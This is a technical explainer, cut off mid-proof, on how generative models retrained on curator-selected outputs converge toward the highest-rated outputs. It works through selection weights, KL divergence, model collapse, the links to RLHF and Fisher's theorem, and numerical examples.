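# Convergence of reward-curated retraining loops: what is proved, and how it relates to RLHF

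## What is a reward-curated retraining loop?

A reward-curated retraining loop trains a generative model (a program that produces text, images or other data) on a selection of its own outputs. The current model produces candidates, a curator picks the ones it prefers, and the next model is trained on those picks. The cycle then repeats with the new model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that under idealized conditions this process pushes the model toward the outputs its curator rates highest, until its outputs no longer vary in reward. This happens even though no step explicitly maximizes reward. Training only fits the next model to the outputs the curator kept, without using scores or rejected candidates.

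The standard example comes from image generators. A user of Midjourney, a text-to-image service, types a prompt into a public channel on Discord, and Midjourney returns four images. The user then requests a high-resolution version, or "upscale", of their favorite. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *JourneyDB*, crawled that channel and compiled a public dataset of 4,692,751 images with their prompts. According to Ferbach and colleagues, the dataset includes only upscaled images, so anyone who trains an image generator on it is training on outputs that users have already selected. Sun and colleagues intended the dataset for training and testing models that caption generated images or answer questions about them, so it is better evidence that users select images than that generators are retrained on those images. LAION-5B, a web-crawled image collection that developers have used to train the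 generator Stable Diffusion, is better evidence that generated images return to the training data. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found images from several earlier generators in it.

The curator can be a person or a model. The LAION-Aesthetics datasets contain synthetic images that were selected by a reward model, a network trained on human ratings to predict new ones. *MONAL* (2024) describes automated workflows in which large models both generate synthetic data and filter it. The mathematics is the same for any curator whose choices follow a stable pattern of preference.

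### One round, step by step

The proofs treat a generative model as a probability distribution p, which gives every possible output x a probability p(x) (for images, strictly speaking, a density). Prompts drop out of the notation, and one can read p as the distribution of responses to a single prompt. The initial model is p₀ and the model after t rounds is pₜ. The curator's taste enters as a reward r(x), a number that is higher the more the curator favours x. One round then goes as follows:

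1. Draw K candidates x₁, …, x_K independently from pₜ.
2. Let the curator pick one of them, each candidate's chance being proportional to e^(r(x)).
3. Repeat this many times, collect the picks, and fit the next model pₜ₊₁ to them by maximum likelihood.

The picking rule comes from the statistics of paired comparison. For two candidates it is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

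P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = e^(r(x₁)) / (e^(r(x₁)) + e^(r(x₂))).

When two candidates have equal rewards, the curator is equally likely to pick either. If one candidate's reward is higher by one unit, the curator picks it 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by three units, about 95 percent of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the differences ten times larger, and the curator then almost always picks the better candidate.

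For K candidates, the denominator becomes the sum of e^r over all of them. This extension rests on the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which states that the odds between two candidates do not depend on which others are available. Four images with rewards 2, 1, 0 and 0 have about a 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent chance of being chosen, and the first is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the second, whatever the other two look like. This is a strong assumption. People who see three near-copies and one distinct image may well choose between two kinds of picture rather than among four candidates, in which case Luce's rule gives the wrong odds.

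Maximum likelihood, the usual way of training generative models, means choosing the model that gives the training data the highest average log-probability. If the data are 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and the model can represent any distribution, the best fit gives A probability 0.7. In general, the best fit for such a model is the distribution of the training data, so the next model in the loop is exactly the distribution of the curator's picks.

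Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and produces each half of the time. The curator picks one output from each pair (K = 2). A quarter of the pairs contain only A, a quarter contain only B, and half contain one of each. The curator picks A from 73 percent of the mixed pairs, so A makes up about 62 percent of all picks and has that probability under the next model. After another round, its probability is about 72 percent. Each round multiplies every output's probability by a selection weight H, which is larger for outputs with higher reward.

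Developers may also mix other data into the training set. Ferbach and colleagues take a fraction α = 1/(1+λ) of each round's training data from a fixed reference distribution, which can be real data or the initial model, and the remaining λ/(1+λ) from the curator's picks. When α = 0, the loop trains only on curated outputs.

### How far apart are two models?

Convergence theorems need a measure of distance between distributions. The one that appears most often here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

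D(p‖q) = the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over outputs x drawn from p.

The KL divergence D(p‖q) is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order of the two. If a limit q produces only A, and a model p produces A 99 percent of the time and B the rest, then D(q‖p) is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, but D(p‖q) is infinite because B has probability zero under q. Ferbach and colleagues state the convergence of the purely curated loop with the limit first and the model second. In the opposite order the divergence would stay infinite, because selection makes inferior outputs rarer at every round but never brings their probability to exactly zero, unless the initial model already produced only top-rated outputs. When reference data enters the loop, they put the model first and bound its divergence from the reference.

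KL divergence also explains why the best maximum-likelihood fit is the data distribution itself. When the data follow q, the average log-probability under a model p is below its maximum by exactly D(q‖p), which is zero only when p = q.

Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outputs. In the example with A and B, it is 0.01 in either order.

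The practical method most similar to the loop is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of outputs and then train a model to score highly on it. In the KL-regularized version, they maximize the expected reward r(x) minus β times the KL divergence D(π‖π₀), where π is the new model and π₀ is the starting one. The solution is π₀ multiplied by e^(r(x)/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

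### Loops without a curator

Early research on retraining loops studied loops without selection. Researchers worried that if the web filled with synthetic content, developers who scrape it would train new models on the output of old ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) called the resulting decay model collapse. Early on, the models lose the tails of the original distribution, which contain its rare outputs. Later they converge to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance.

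In the simplest case, there are finitely many possible outputs, and each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training sample. An output with probability below 1/M appears less than once on average in a sample of M items. If a sample misses an output, the next model gives it probability zero, and no later model can bring it back. Outputs disappear by chance until the model collapses to a single one, and the chance that a given output is the one that remains equals its original probability.

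Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned successive generations of OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, each on text generated by the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced text about jackrabbits with variously coloured tails. The degradation was minor when each generation's training data included a tenth of the original data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time until a model stops producing a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. When a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to n samples drawn from the previous fit, its spread vanishes after roughly n rounds.

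Alemohammad and colleagues worked mostly with image generators and compared three regimes: training on synthetic data alone, adding a fixed set of real data, and adding fresh real data at each generation. In their experiments, fixed real data delayed decay, and only enough fresh data prevented it. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that retraining is stable even with fixed real data, provided that the first model is good enough and the real share is large enough. Their experiments with image models supported this at moderate synthetic shares. The two results conflict less directly because the set-ups differ: Alemohammad and colleagues trained every generation from scratch, whereas Bertrand and colleagues continued from the previous model. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, let real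 and synthetic data accumulate while training each generation on a subset of fixed size, and observed slow degradation rather than the explosion others had warned of.

Some of this early work did include a form of curation. Alemohammad and colleagues noted that people rarely publish random samples; they cherry-pick, or set the generator to favour typical, polished outputs. The experiments imitated this by biasing sampling towards each model's most probable outputs. This maintained quality, but diversity fell faster than without the bias. However, a human curator may well prefer something the model seldom produces, which this bias would not favour. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, instead used a physics simulator to correct synthetic human motion before training on it. That requires knowing what a correct output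 looks like, whereas a curator only needs preferences.

Applied work had found that curated synthetic data could improve models, and other studies had found that this kind of feedback amplified bias, but the existing theory of retraining loops did not cover curation. Ferbach and colleagues asked which distribution a model ends up learning when it retrains on curated samples, and how that distribution relates to the reward behind the curator's choices.

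### What the main theorems assume

Four idealizations make the question tractable.

1. The fit is exact. The next model can represent any distribution whatever, and training finds the best one. Real networks have limited capacity and imperfect optimizers.
2. Samples are unlimited. Training uses the full distribution of picks, so no output disappears because a finite sample missed it.
3. The reward is fixed. The same r governs every round, the curator follows Luce's rule exactly, and r has a finite upper limit on what the initial model can produce. The limit is a mild demand for images, since pixel values lie in a bounded range and any continuous reward on them is then bounded as well.
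4. There is one model. It generates all the candidates and retrains on its own selected outputs, with or without reference data, and no other system contributes to the training set.

Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to errors from finite samples, limited expressiveness and flawed training. Assuming exact fit and unlimited samples removes all of these errors. Without a curator, each model in the loop then reproduces its predecessor perfectly, so nothing changes. Any change in the idealized curated loop therefore comes from selection, which simplifies the proofs. A real loop also has losses from these errors.

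The assumption of a fixed reward is easier to doubt. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* points out that curation in practice is often noisy, and that some of it is deliberate manipulation. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, object that people's tastes shift as they see what models produce, so r depends on the history of the loop. The loop also assumes a single model, whereas developers scrape a web to which many systems contribute. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research has examined the long-term effects of models training on one another's data.

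## What does one round of selection do to the model?

When the loop trains only on curated outputs, one round turns the model pₜ into

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x),

where H(x) is the selection weight of output x. Because an exact refit copies the distribution of the curator's picks, deriving H only requires finding that distribution, and a symmetry among the K candidates gives it explicitly.

### Deriving the update

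Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that no model other than this exact copy fits the picks equally well, provided that the initial model has finite entropy. Entropy is the average of −log p₀(x) over the model's own outputs, and it is always finite if the model has finitely many possible outputs. For continuous data such as images, it may not be finite, and the average log-probability that training maximizes could then be infinite and unable to rank one model above another.

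To find how likely the pick is to be x, number the candidates 1 to K. The pick is x if the curator picks candidate 1 and that candidate happens to be x, or picks candidate 2 and that one is x, and so on. The curator picks only one candidate, so these cases exclude each other and their probabilities add up. They are also equally likely, because all candidates come independently from the same model and Luce's rule ignores their order. The total is therefore K times the probability of the first case. Candidate 1 is x with probability pₜ(x), and it then wins against its rivals x₂, …, x_K with probability

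e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + e^(r(x₂)) + … + e^(r(x_K))).

The average of this winning chance over rivals drawn from pₜ, multiplied by K, is the selection weight:

H(x) = K · E[ e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + e^(r(x₂)) + … + e^(r(x_K))) ].

Ferbach and colleagues derive the update in this way, using densities and integrals instead of probabilities and sums. A curator who picked at random would choose each candidate with probability 1/K, so the factor K makes H(x) the ratio of x's chance of winning to its chance under a random pick. x becomes more common if H(x) is above 1 and rarer if it is below 1.

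Suppose a model has two outputs, A and B, where e^r is 3 for A and 1 for B, and the initial model produces A with probability 0.1. With K = 2, a candidate A is paired with another A with probability 0.1, and is then selected half the time. It is paired with B with probability 0.9, and is then selected three quarters of the time. Its overall chance of being selected is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725, so H(A) = 2 × 0.725 = 1.45. The same calculation for B gives H(B) = 0.95. After one round, the model produces A with probability 0.1 × 1.45 = 0.145 and B with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

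If the current probability of A is p, the same reasoning gives H(A) = 1.5 − 0.5p, and the new probability of A is p(1.5 − 0.5p). The weight H(A) shrinks as A becomes more common, because A then competes against itself more often. H depends on both the output and the current model, so it must be recomputed every round.

### Four properties of the selection weight

H averages to 1 over the current model's outputs, because pₜ(x)H(x) is the new probability of x and the new probabilities sum to 1. An output can therefore gain probability only if another loses it. In the two-output example, the average is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.

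H depends on x only through the reward r(x), so selection multiplies the probabilities of equally rated outputs by the same factor. The ratio between those probabilities therefore stays the same as in the initial model. For example, suppose A is really two images, both with e^r = 3, which the initial model produces with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02. Both become more common, but the first stays four times as likely as the second after any number of rounds.

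H increases with the reward. For any fixed set of rivals, the winning chance has the form z/(z + c), where z is e^(r(x)) and c is the positive total for the rivals, and this fraction grows with z. An output with a higher reward therefore has a better chance against every possible set of rivals, and so also on average. Wei and colleagues made this quantitative for bounded rewards. Write R for the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of e^r. If the reward of x exceeds that of y by at least δ, then

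H(y)/H(x) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−δ)) · (K − 1)/(R + K − 1).

The right-hand side is below 1 and does not depend on pₜ, so the odds of y against x shrink by at least this factor in every round. For A and B with K = 2, the bound is 5/6, so the odds of A against B grow by at least a fifth per round. They actually grow faster, by a factor of about 1.5 while A is rare, and the factor approaches 2 as A's probability approaches 1.

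Finally, H is always below K, because it is K times an output's chance of winning, and that chance is below 1 since its rivals always have some chance too. With K = 2, no output can more than double its probability in one round, however much the curator likes it. An output that the model produces once in a million times needs at least 19 rounds to reach a probability of one half. With K = 4, it needs at least 10. An output that the initial model never produces stays at probability zero, because selection only multiplies existing probabilities. Ferbach and colleagues regard a small K as regularization, because it prevents the model from concentrating too sharply on highly rated outputs in a single round.

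### What happens with very many candidates?

The formula for H contains an average over K − 1 random rivals, which makes it awkward to iterate. It becomes much simpler when K is large. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by K gives

H(x) = E[ e^(r(x)) / ( e^(r(x))/K + ((K − 1)/K) · Y ) ],

where Y is the average of e^r over the rivals. As K grows, the first term in the denominator vanishes. The rivals are independent draws from pₜ, so by the law of large numbers Y settles at the average of e^r under pₜ. In the limit,

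H(x) = e^(r(x)) / E[e^r], with the average taken under pₜ.

This is Lemma 2.1 of Ferbach and colleagues, who assume that the average of e^r is finite. Y converges for almost every sequence of rivals, but H is an average over all of them, and a few pools of exceptionally weak rivals could distort it. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) rule this out in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* by assuming a bounded reward. The fraction inside the average then never exceeds R, for any K and any set of rivals, so by the dominated convergence theorem the limit of the average equals the average of the limit.

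In the large-K limit, one round multiplies the model's probability of each output x by e^(r(x)) and then rescales. This operation is called an exponential tilt, and the KL-regularized RLHF solution with β = 1 has the same form. Because the rescaling factor is the same for every output, the odds between two outputs change by a factor of e to the power of their difference in reward, regardless of what else the model produces.

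For A and B that factor is 3, so the odds of A start at 1:9 and become 3:9, 9:9 and 27:9 over the first three rounds. The probability of A reaches one half after two rounds, compared with five when K = 2.

| Round | K = 2 | K = 4 | Large-K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.186 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.207 | 0.323 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.509 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.392 | 0.702 | 0.900 |
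| 5 | 0.511 | 0.848 | 0.964 |

All three columns move in the same direction, and the number of candidates, K, determines how fast. With K = 2, the model needs eleven rounds to pass the level that the large-K loop reaches in five.

### Why do fewer candidates slow the change?

A curator can only choose between outputs that appear together. If the model produces A 10 percent of the time and B otherwise, 81 percent of pairs contain only B and 1 percent contain only A. The curator's preference for A affects the choice only in the remaining 18 percent. With ten candidates instead of two, about 65 percent of pools contain at least one A, so the preference affects the choice far more often.

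The formula also shows this, because a candidate's own e^r is part of the total it is divided by. While A is rare, the other candidates are nearly all B, so A's chance of being selected is close to 3/(3 + K − 1). That is 1.5 times its chance in a blind draw for K = 2, 2 times for K = 4 and 2.5 times for K = 10. The advantage approaches the full factor of 3 only when the pool is so large that a single A hardly changes the total.

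Even with a large K, a curator following Luce's rule still picks many inferior candidates. With ten candidates, the next model produces A with probability only 0.22, and no number of candidates raises this above 0.25 in the first round. A curator who always took the best of ten would pick A whenever it appeared, raising the probability to 0.65. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects the two kinds of selection through a temperature that divides all rewards. Adding candidates does not turn Luce's rule into always taking the best, but lowering the temperature towards zero does.

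### How good is the large-K approximation?

Nobody can compare infinitely many images, so results for the large-K limit are useful only if it is close to what happens with finitely many candidates. Falahati and colleagues bound the gap. If the reward is bounded and K is at least 3, then for every output x

|H_K(x) − H_∞(x)| ≤ C₁ · √(log K / K) + C₂/K,

where H_K is the weight for K candidates and H_∞ is its large-K limit. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend only on the smallest and largest values of e^r. They do not depend on the output or on the current model, so the same bound applies at every round.

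The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded random quantities, to show that the rivals' average Y differs from its expected value by more than a multiple of √(log K / K) with probability at most 2/K. For smaller deviations, the error in H is at most proportional to the deviation. Larger deviations may cause a larger error, but the error stays bounded and these deviations are too rare to matter.

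This bound is pessimistic. In the first round of the two-output example, H(A) is 2.21 with ten candidates and 2.47 with a hundred, and its limit is 2.5. The error falls by a factor of more than nine, while √(log K / K) falls by a factor of only about two. The bound is loose because the proof counts every deviation of Y at its full size, even though strong pools largely offset weak ones in the average. For bounded rewards, the error left after this cancellation is of order 1/K.

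*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also has a bound of order 1/K, for the distribution as a whole. It treats the same selection rule as a way of answering a prompt: a language model generates K responses and returns one of them by Luce's rule, without any retraining. The KL divergence of the large-K distribution from the K-candidate distribution, with the former first, is at most

log(1 + V/K),

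where V is the variance of e^r under the current model divided by the square of its mean. In the two-output example V is 0.25 at the start. Even for K = 2 the bound is only 0.12, and the actual divergence is about 0.04.

The approximation can fail when V is large. Suppose A has probability 0.001 and its reward is 10 units higher than B's, which makes its e^r about 22,000 times as large. In the large-K limit, A's probability rises to 0.96 in one round. With four candidates it cannot exceed 0.004, because at most that share of the pools contains an A, and with a hundred candidates it reaches only about 0.095. V is about 900 here, so the bound becomes small only when K is well into the thousands. The large-K limit is a fair guide to a round in which rewards are similar or good outputs are common, but it greatly overstates how quickly a person choosing among four images can make a rare, excellent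 image more common.

A modest error in one round can grow over several. With K = 4, the probability of A in the two-output example is 0.06 below the large-K value after one round and 0.24 below it after three. Falahati and colleagues bound the error of a single update from a given model. A bound over several rounds would also have to account for the finite-K and large-K loops starting each later round from different models.

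## Why does expected reward rise while its variance vanishes?

Each round of selection raises the model's average of e^r, and the more its outputs differ in reward, the larger the guaranteed rise. Write mₜ for the average of e^r under pₜ, Varₜ for the variance of e^r, and r* for the highest reward available to the initial model. Lemma 2.2 of Ferbach and colleagues states that in a loop trained only on curated outputs,

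mₜ₊₁ ≥ mₜ + ((K − 1)/K) · Varₜ / e^(r*).

The average can never exceed e^(r*). If the variance stayed large, the average would eventually pass this limit, so the variance must shrink to zero. The lemma requires r* to be finite. The initial model must also give positive probability to rewards within any margin of r*, however small, but it need not produce any output with reward exactly r*.

### Proof of the inequality

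Take one pool of K candidates, and let s₁, …, s_K be their values of e^r and S the total. The curator picks candidate i with probability sᵢ/S, so the expected e^r of the pick is (s₁² + … + s_K²)/S. A curator who picked blindly would get S/K on average. The advantage of selection over a blind pick is therefore

(s₁² + … + s_K²)/S − S/K = ( K(s₁² + … + s_K²) − S² ) / (K·S).

The numerator on the right equals the sum of (sᵢ − sⱼ)² over all pairs of candidates. Multiplying out the squares gives K − 1 copies of each sᵢ², because each candidate belongs to K − 1 pairs, and one term −2sᵢsⱼ for each pair. Expanding S² in the numerator leaves the same terms. The advantage is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if all candidates in the pool have the same reward.

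Now average over all pools. A blind pick among independent draws from pₜ is itself a draw from pₜ, so S/K averages to mₜ. The next model is the distribution of the curator's picks, so the first term averages to mₜ₊₁. After multiplying by K,

K·mₜ₊₁ = K·mₜ + E[ Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ)² / S ],

where the sum runs over pairs with i < j. This equation is exact, but S differs from pool to pool. It is at most K·e^(r*), and putting this larger number in the denominator can only make the fraction smaller. Two independent draws differ by 2Varₜ in expected square, and there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Hence

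K·mₜ₊₁ ≥ K·mₜ + Σ 2Varₜ / (K·e^(r*))
= K·mₜ + (K(K − 1)/2) · 2Varₜ / (K·e^(r*))
= K·mₜ + (K − 1) · Varₜ / e^(r*).

Dividing by K gives the lemma. The lemma is correct, but the preprint by Ferbach and colleagues has misprints in these three lines. Each starts with "≤", which would turn the guarantee into an upper bound, and the last has the average under pₜ₊₁ on both sides.

In the running example (e^r is 3 for A and 1 for B, and A starts at probability 0.1), the average of e^r is 1.2 and its variance is 0.36. For K = 2, the lemma guarantees a gain of at least ½ · 0.36/3 = 0.06, so the new average is at least 1.26. The actual new average is 0.145 · 3 + 0.855 · 1 = 1.29. Only pairs with one A and one B contribute to the gain, and in those pairs S is 4, whereas the proof replaces it with 6. The actual gain is therefore 1.5 times the guaranteed gain in every round.

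The factor (K − 1)/K also understates the benefit of a larger pool. It rises from one half at K = 2 towards 1, so extra candidates can at most double the guaranteed gain. In the first round of the example, the actual gain rises from 0.09 with two candidates towards 0.3 as K grows without bound.

### Why the variance goes to zero

The gains from round 0 to round T add up to the total climb, which is at most e^(r*) − m₀. Applying the lemma to each round and rearranging gives

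Var₀ + Var₁ + … + Var_T ≤ (K/(K − 1)) · e^(r*) · (e^(r*) − m₀).

The right-hand side does not depend on T, so the variances sum to at most this fixed number however long the loop runs. Since none of them is negative, they must tend to zero.

For the example with K = 2, the upper bound on the sum of the variances is 2 · 3 · 1.8 = 10.8. The actual sum is 7.2, because each round's gain in expected reward is exactly a quarter of the variance and the gains add up to 1.8. The bound also implies that at most 108 of the successive models can have a variance of 0.1 or more, and the actual number is eleven.

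Zero variance does not guarantee high reward. A model that produces only B has no variance in reward, and the curator cannot improve it. The proof must therefore rule out the loop settling at a mediocre reward, which it does by showing that the share of outputs above any given reward threshold never falls. If k of the K candidates in a pool are above the threshold, their average e^r is higher than that of the rest, so the curator picks one of them with probability at least k/K, the chance under a uniformly random pick.

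Now choose a small margin ε, and let δ be the initial probability of outputs whose e^r is within ε of the maximum. This probability is positive by the definition of r*, and it never falls. As long as the average of e^r is more than 2ε below the maximum, these outputs are at least ε above the average, so the variance is at least ε²δ. The lemma then guarantees a gain of at least a fixed size in every such round, and there can only be finitely many of them. The average therefore comes within 2ε of e^(r*) and stays there. As this holds for every ε, the average converges to e^(r*). (Ferbach and colleagues define the top group by a margin in r, but the bound on the variance requires a margin in e^r, as used here.)

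This argument gives a very loose bound on the speed. With ε = 0.1 in the example, it guarantees only that the average passes 2.8 within about 9,600 rounds, while the loop with K = 2 takes nine.

### Does the average of r itself rise?

The lemma concerns e^r, and a higher average of e^r does not imply a higher average of r, because the exponential weights increases in r more heavily than decreases. If a model's outputs all had e^r = 1 and were replaced by an even mixture of outputs with e^r = 0.1 and e^r = 2.9, the average of e^r would rise to 1.5, but the average of r would fall from 0 to about −0.62.

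Selection cannot make such an exchange, because the selection weight H increases with the reward. One round changes the average of any quantity f(x) by the average of f(x)(H(x) − 1), which is the covariance of f and H, since H averages to 1. Zhao and colleagues write this kind of covariance in terms of two independent draws X and X′ from the current model:

Cov(f, H) = ½ · E[ (f(X) − f(X′)) · (H(X) − H(X′)) ].

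If f increases with the reward, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so the covariance cannot be negative. Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to e^r, but it also works for r. In the example with K = 2, the average of r rises from 0.110 to 0.159 in the first round.

The variance of r vanishes too if rewards also have a lower bound. When e^r is always at least some positive number c, two rewards differ by at most 1/c times the difference between their exponentials, so the variance of r is at most Varₜ/c².

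### Variance can rise before it falls

A variance that vanishes in the long run need not shrink at every step. In the large-K limit, the example develops as follows:

| Round | Probability of A | Average of e^r | Variance of e^r | Gain in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
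| 4 | 0.90 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The initial model's rewards vary little because nearly all its outputs are B. As A spreads, the outputs become more mixed and the variance rises, peaking when A and B are equally common. With K = 2, the same rise takes five rounds. Someone who measured reward variance over the first few rounds could easily conclude that curation was making the model more diverse.

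Whether the variance rises or falls at first depends on the skewness of the rewards. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari, 2025) studies selection in populations whose members grow at different constant rates r. After time t, each type's share is its initial share times e^(rt), rescaled so that the shares sum to 1. With r as the reward, the large-K loop passes through exactly these distributions at t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The mean of r changes at a rate equal to its variance, and the variance changes at a rate equal to the third cumulant, a measure of skewness that is positive when the long tail is on the high side. If a model produces mostly ordinary outputs and a few excellent ones, its rewards have such a tail, so selection at first increases their variance.

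### What disappears is variance in reward

A model with zero variance in reward can still produce many different outputs, because equally rated outputs keep their initial proportions. If A stands for two equally rated images, one initially four times as likely as the other, the model ends up producing them 80 and 20 percent of the time. Two thousand images would also keep their initial proportions if the curator rated them all equally.

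A model is a fixed point of the purely curated loop exactly when all its outputs have the same reward. If two reward levels both have positive probability, some pools contain both, so the sum of squared differences in those pools is positive and the average of e^r rises. If all outputs have the same reward, H equals 1 everywhere and retraining leaves the model unchanged. Ferbach and colleagues prove this equivalence even for rewards with no upper limit.

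The variety that survives thus depends on how many outputs tie for the highest reward. In an experiment with points drawn from a mixture of eight bell curves, Ferbach and colleagues gave the same reward to every point within distance 1 of a chosen centre so that the process would not collapse to a single point. A reward network that scores each image to many decimal places will rarely produce exact ties, so it does not prevent this collapse. However, near-ties take many rounds to resolve. If two images differ in reward by 0.001, the odds between them change by a factor of e^0.001 per round in the large-K limit, and take about 700 rounds to double. When several curators apply different rewards, variance in each of those rewards can also survive.

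### What happens if rewards have no upper limit?

Ferbach and colleagues show in a separate lemma that the average of e^r never falls, even if r is unbounded. But without a bound, the variance need not vanish and the model need not converge.

Suppose that outputs are real numbers, the reward of x is x itself, and the initial model is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is proportional to e^(−x²/2). In the large-K limit, one round multiplies this by e^x, and completing the square gives

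e^(−x²/2) · e^x = e^(1/2) · e^(−(x − 1)²/2).

After rescaling, this is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Each further round raises the mean by 1, so after t rounds the model is normal with mean t and variance 1. The average reward grows without bound, while the variance of r never changes. The variance of e^r, which the lemma concerns, grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 per round. The constant variance of r is consistent with the result of Ahmed and colleagues, because a normal distribution has no skewness to change its variance.

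With finitely many candidates, the model still drifts without limit, but much more slowly. H is always below K, so after t rounds no output has more than Kᵗ times its initial density. Reweighting a standard normal distribution by at most this factor cannot raise its mean above √(2t log K). With four candidates, the mean is below 17 after a hundred rounds, compared with 100 in the large-K limit.

Rewards on real outputs have a maximum. For example, there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so one of them must have the highest reward. But if the maximum is far above the rewards the model's outputs usually get, the lemma guarantees very little. If the maximum in the normal example is 10, then e^(r*) is about 22,000, and the guaranteed gain in the first round is about 0.0002 even in the large-K limit. The actual gain is about 2.8, and for the first few rounds the loop behaves almost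 exactly as if there were no maximum.

### The connection with Fisher's theorem

In the large-K limit, H is e^r divided by its average, so the new average of e^r is the average of e^(2r) divided by mₜ. Subtracting mₜ gives an exact formula for the gain, which Zhao and colleagues also derive:

mₜ₊₁ − mₜ = Varₜ / mₜ.

The figures in the last column of the table follow from it; for example, 0.36/1.2 = 0.3. Because mₜ is at most e^(r*), the gain is always at least the lemma's lower bound.

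Evolutionary biologists know the same formula as a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher stated in 1930. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives it for a population divided into genotypes, each with a fixed fitness, or reproduction rate. Selection multiplies each genotype's share of the population by its fitness divided by the population's mean fitness. Without mutation, mean fitness then rises in each generation by the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness. In the retraining loop, outputs correspond to genotypes, probabilities to shares, e^r to fitness and rounds to generations.

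Fisher's own statement equates the rate of increase in mean fitness with the variance in fitness, without dividing by the mean. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this is wrong for the change in e^r over a whole generation but correct for the instantaneous change in r, which is how Fisher measured fitness. In the large-K example, the average of r rises by 0.165 in the first round. This lies between the variance of r at the start of the round (0.109) and at the end (0.226), as it should if the variance equals the rate of increase at each moment.

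*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, a review, lists two conditions for the theorem, no mutations and an infinitely large population, which correspond respectively to the loop's assumptions of exact fit and unlimited samples. It also specifies that only the additive genetic variance counts, the part that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. This restriction matters when sexual reproduction shuffles genes into new combinations. The idealized loop copies outputs whole, so all of the variance in e^r counts.

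For finite K the analogy is less direct, because each output multiplies by a factor H that depends on the competition and always averages to 1. If fitness means H, mean fitness therefore never rises. In the first round of the example with K = 2, the shift towards A would raise the average of H from 1 to 1.0225 if the weights stayed the same. But stronger competition lowers the weights of both A and B by 0.0225, which cancels the gain. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) describes the general case, in which the change in mean fitness has a second term besides the variance, so variance in fitness always changes the population but may not raise its mean fitness.

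The Price equation, from which Harris derives Fisher's theorem, also applies when K is finite. It splits the change in a trait's average into a selection term, the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, and a mutation term, the average change between parent and offspring. Here the trait is e^r and relative fitness is H. The mutation term is zero because the fit is exact, so the gain in average e^r is exactly the covariance of e^r and H for any number of candidates.

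If training distorts outputs slightly, the second term is no longer zero and can be negative. Harris gives a biological example in which fitness forms a bell-shaped peak and mutations move offspring a random distance. In two dimensions, if mutations are typically as large as the peak is wide, the long-run growth rate is only 38 percent of the fitness at the top, so a population on a much broader peak half as high would outgrow it. By analogy, a generator that reproduces its training data imprecisely could come to favour a wide range of good outputs over a narrow group of better ones, even if the curator always prefers the better ones.

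## What does the loop converge to, and how fast?

If the initial model gives the top level set positive probability, the loop trained only on curated outputs converges to the initial model restricted to that set. Write aₜ for the probability that pₜ gives to the top level set as a whole, and define the limit as

p*(x) = p₀(x)/a₀ for x in the top level set, and 0 for every other x.

Ferbach and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.1 that if a₀ > 0, then D(p*‖pₜ) → 0 as t grows. In their experiment with eight bell curves, the predicted limit p* is the initial density, restricted to the region of equally rated points around the chosen centre and then rescaled.

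### Proof of convergence

The selection weight H depends on an output only through its reward, so it has the same value hₜ for every output in the top level set. One round multiplies each of their probabilities by hₜ, and therefore also their total: aₜ₊₁ = hₜaₜ. The proportions within the set never change, so for every x in it

pₜ(x) = aₜ · p*(x).

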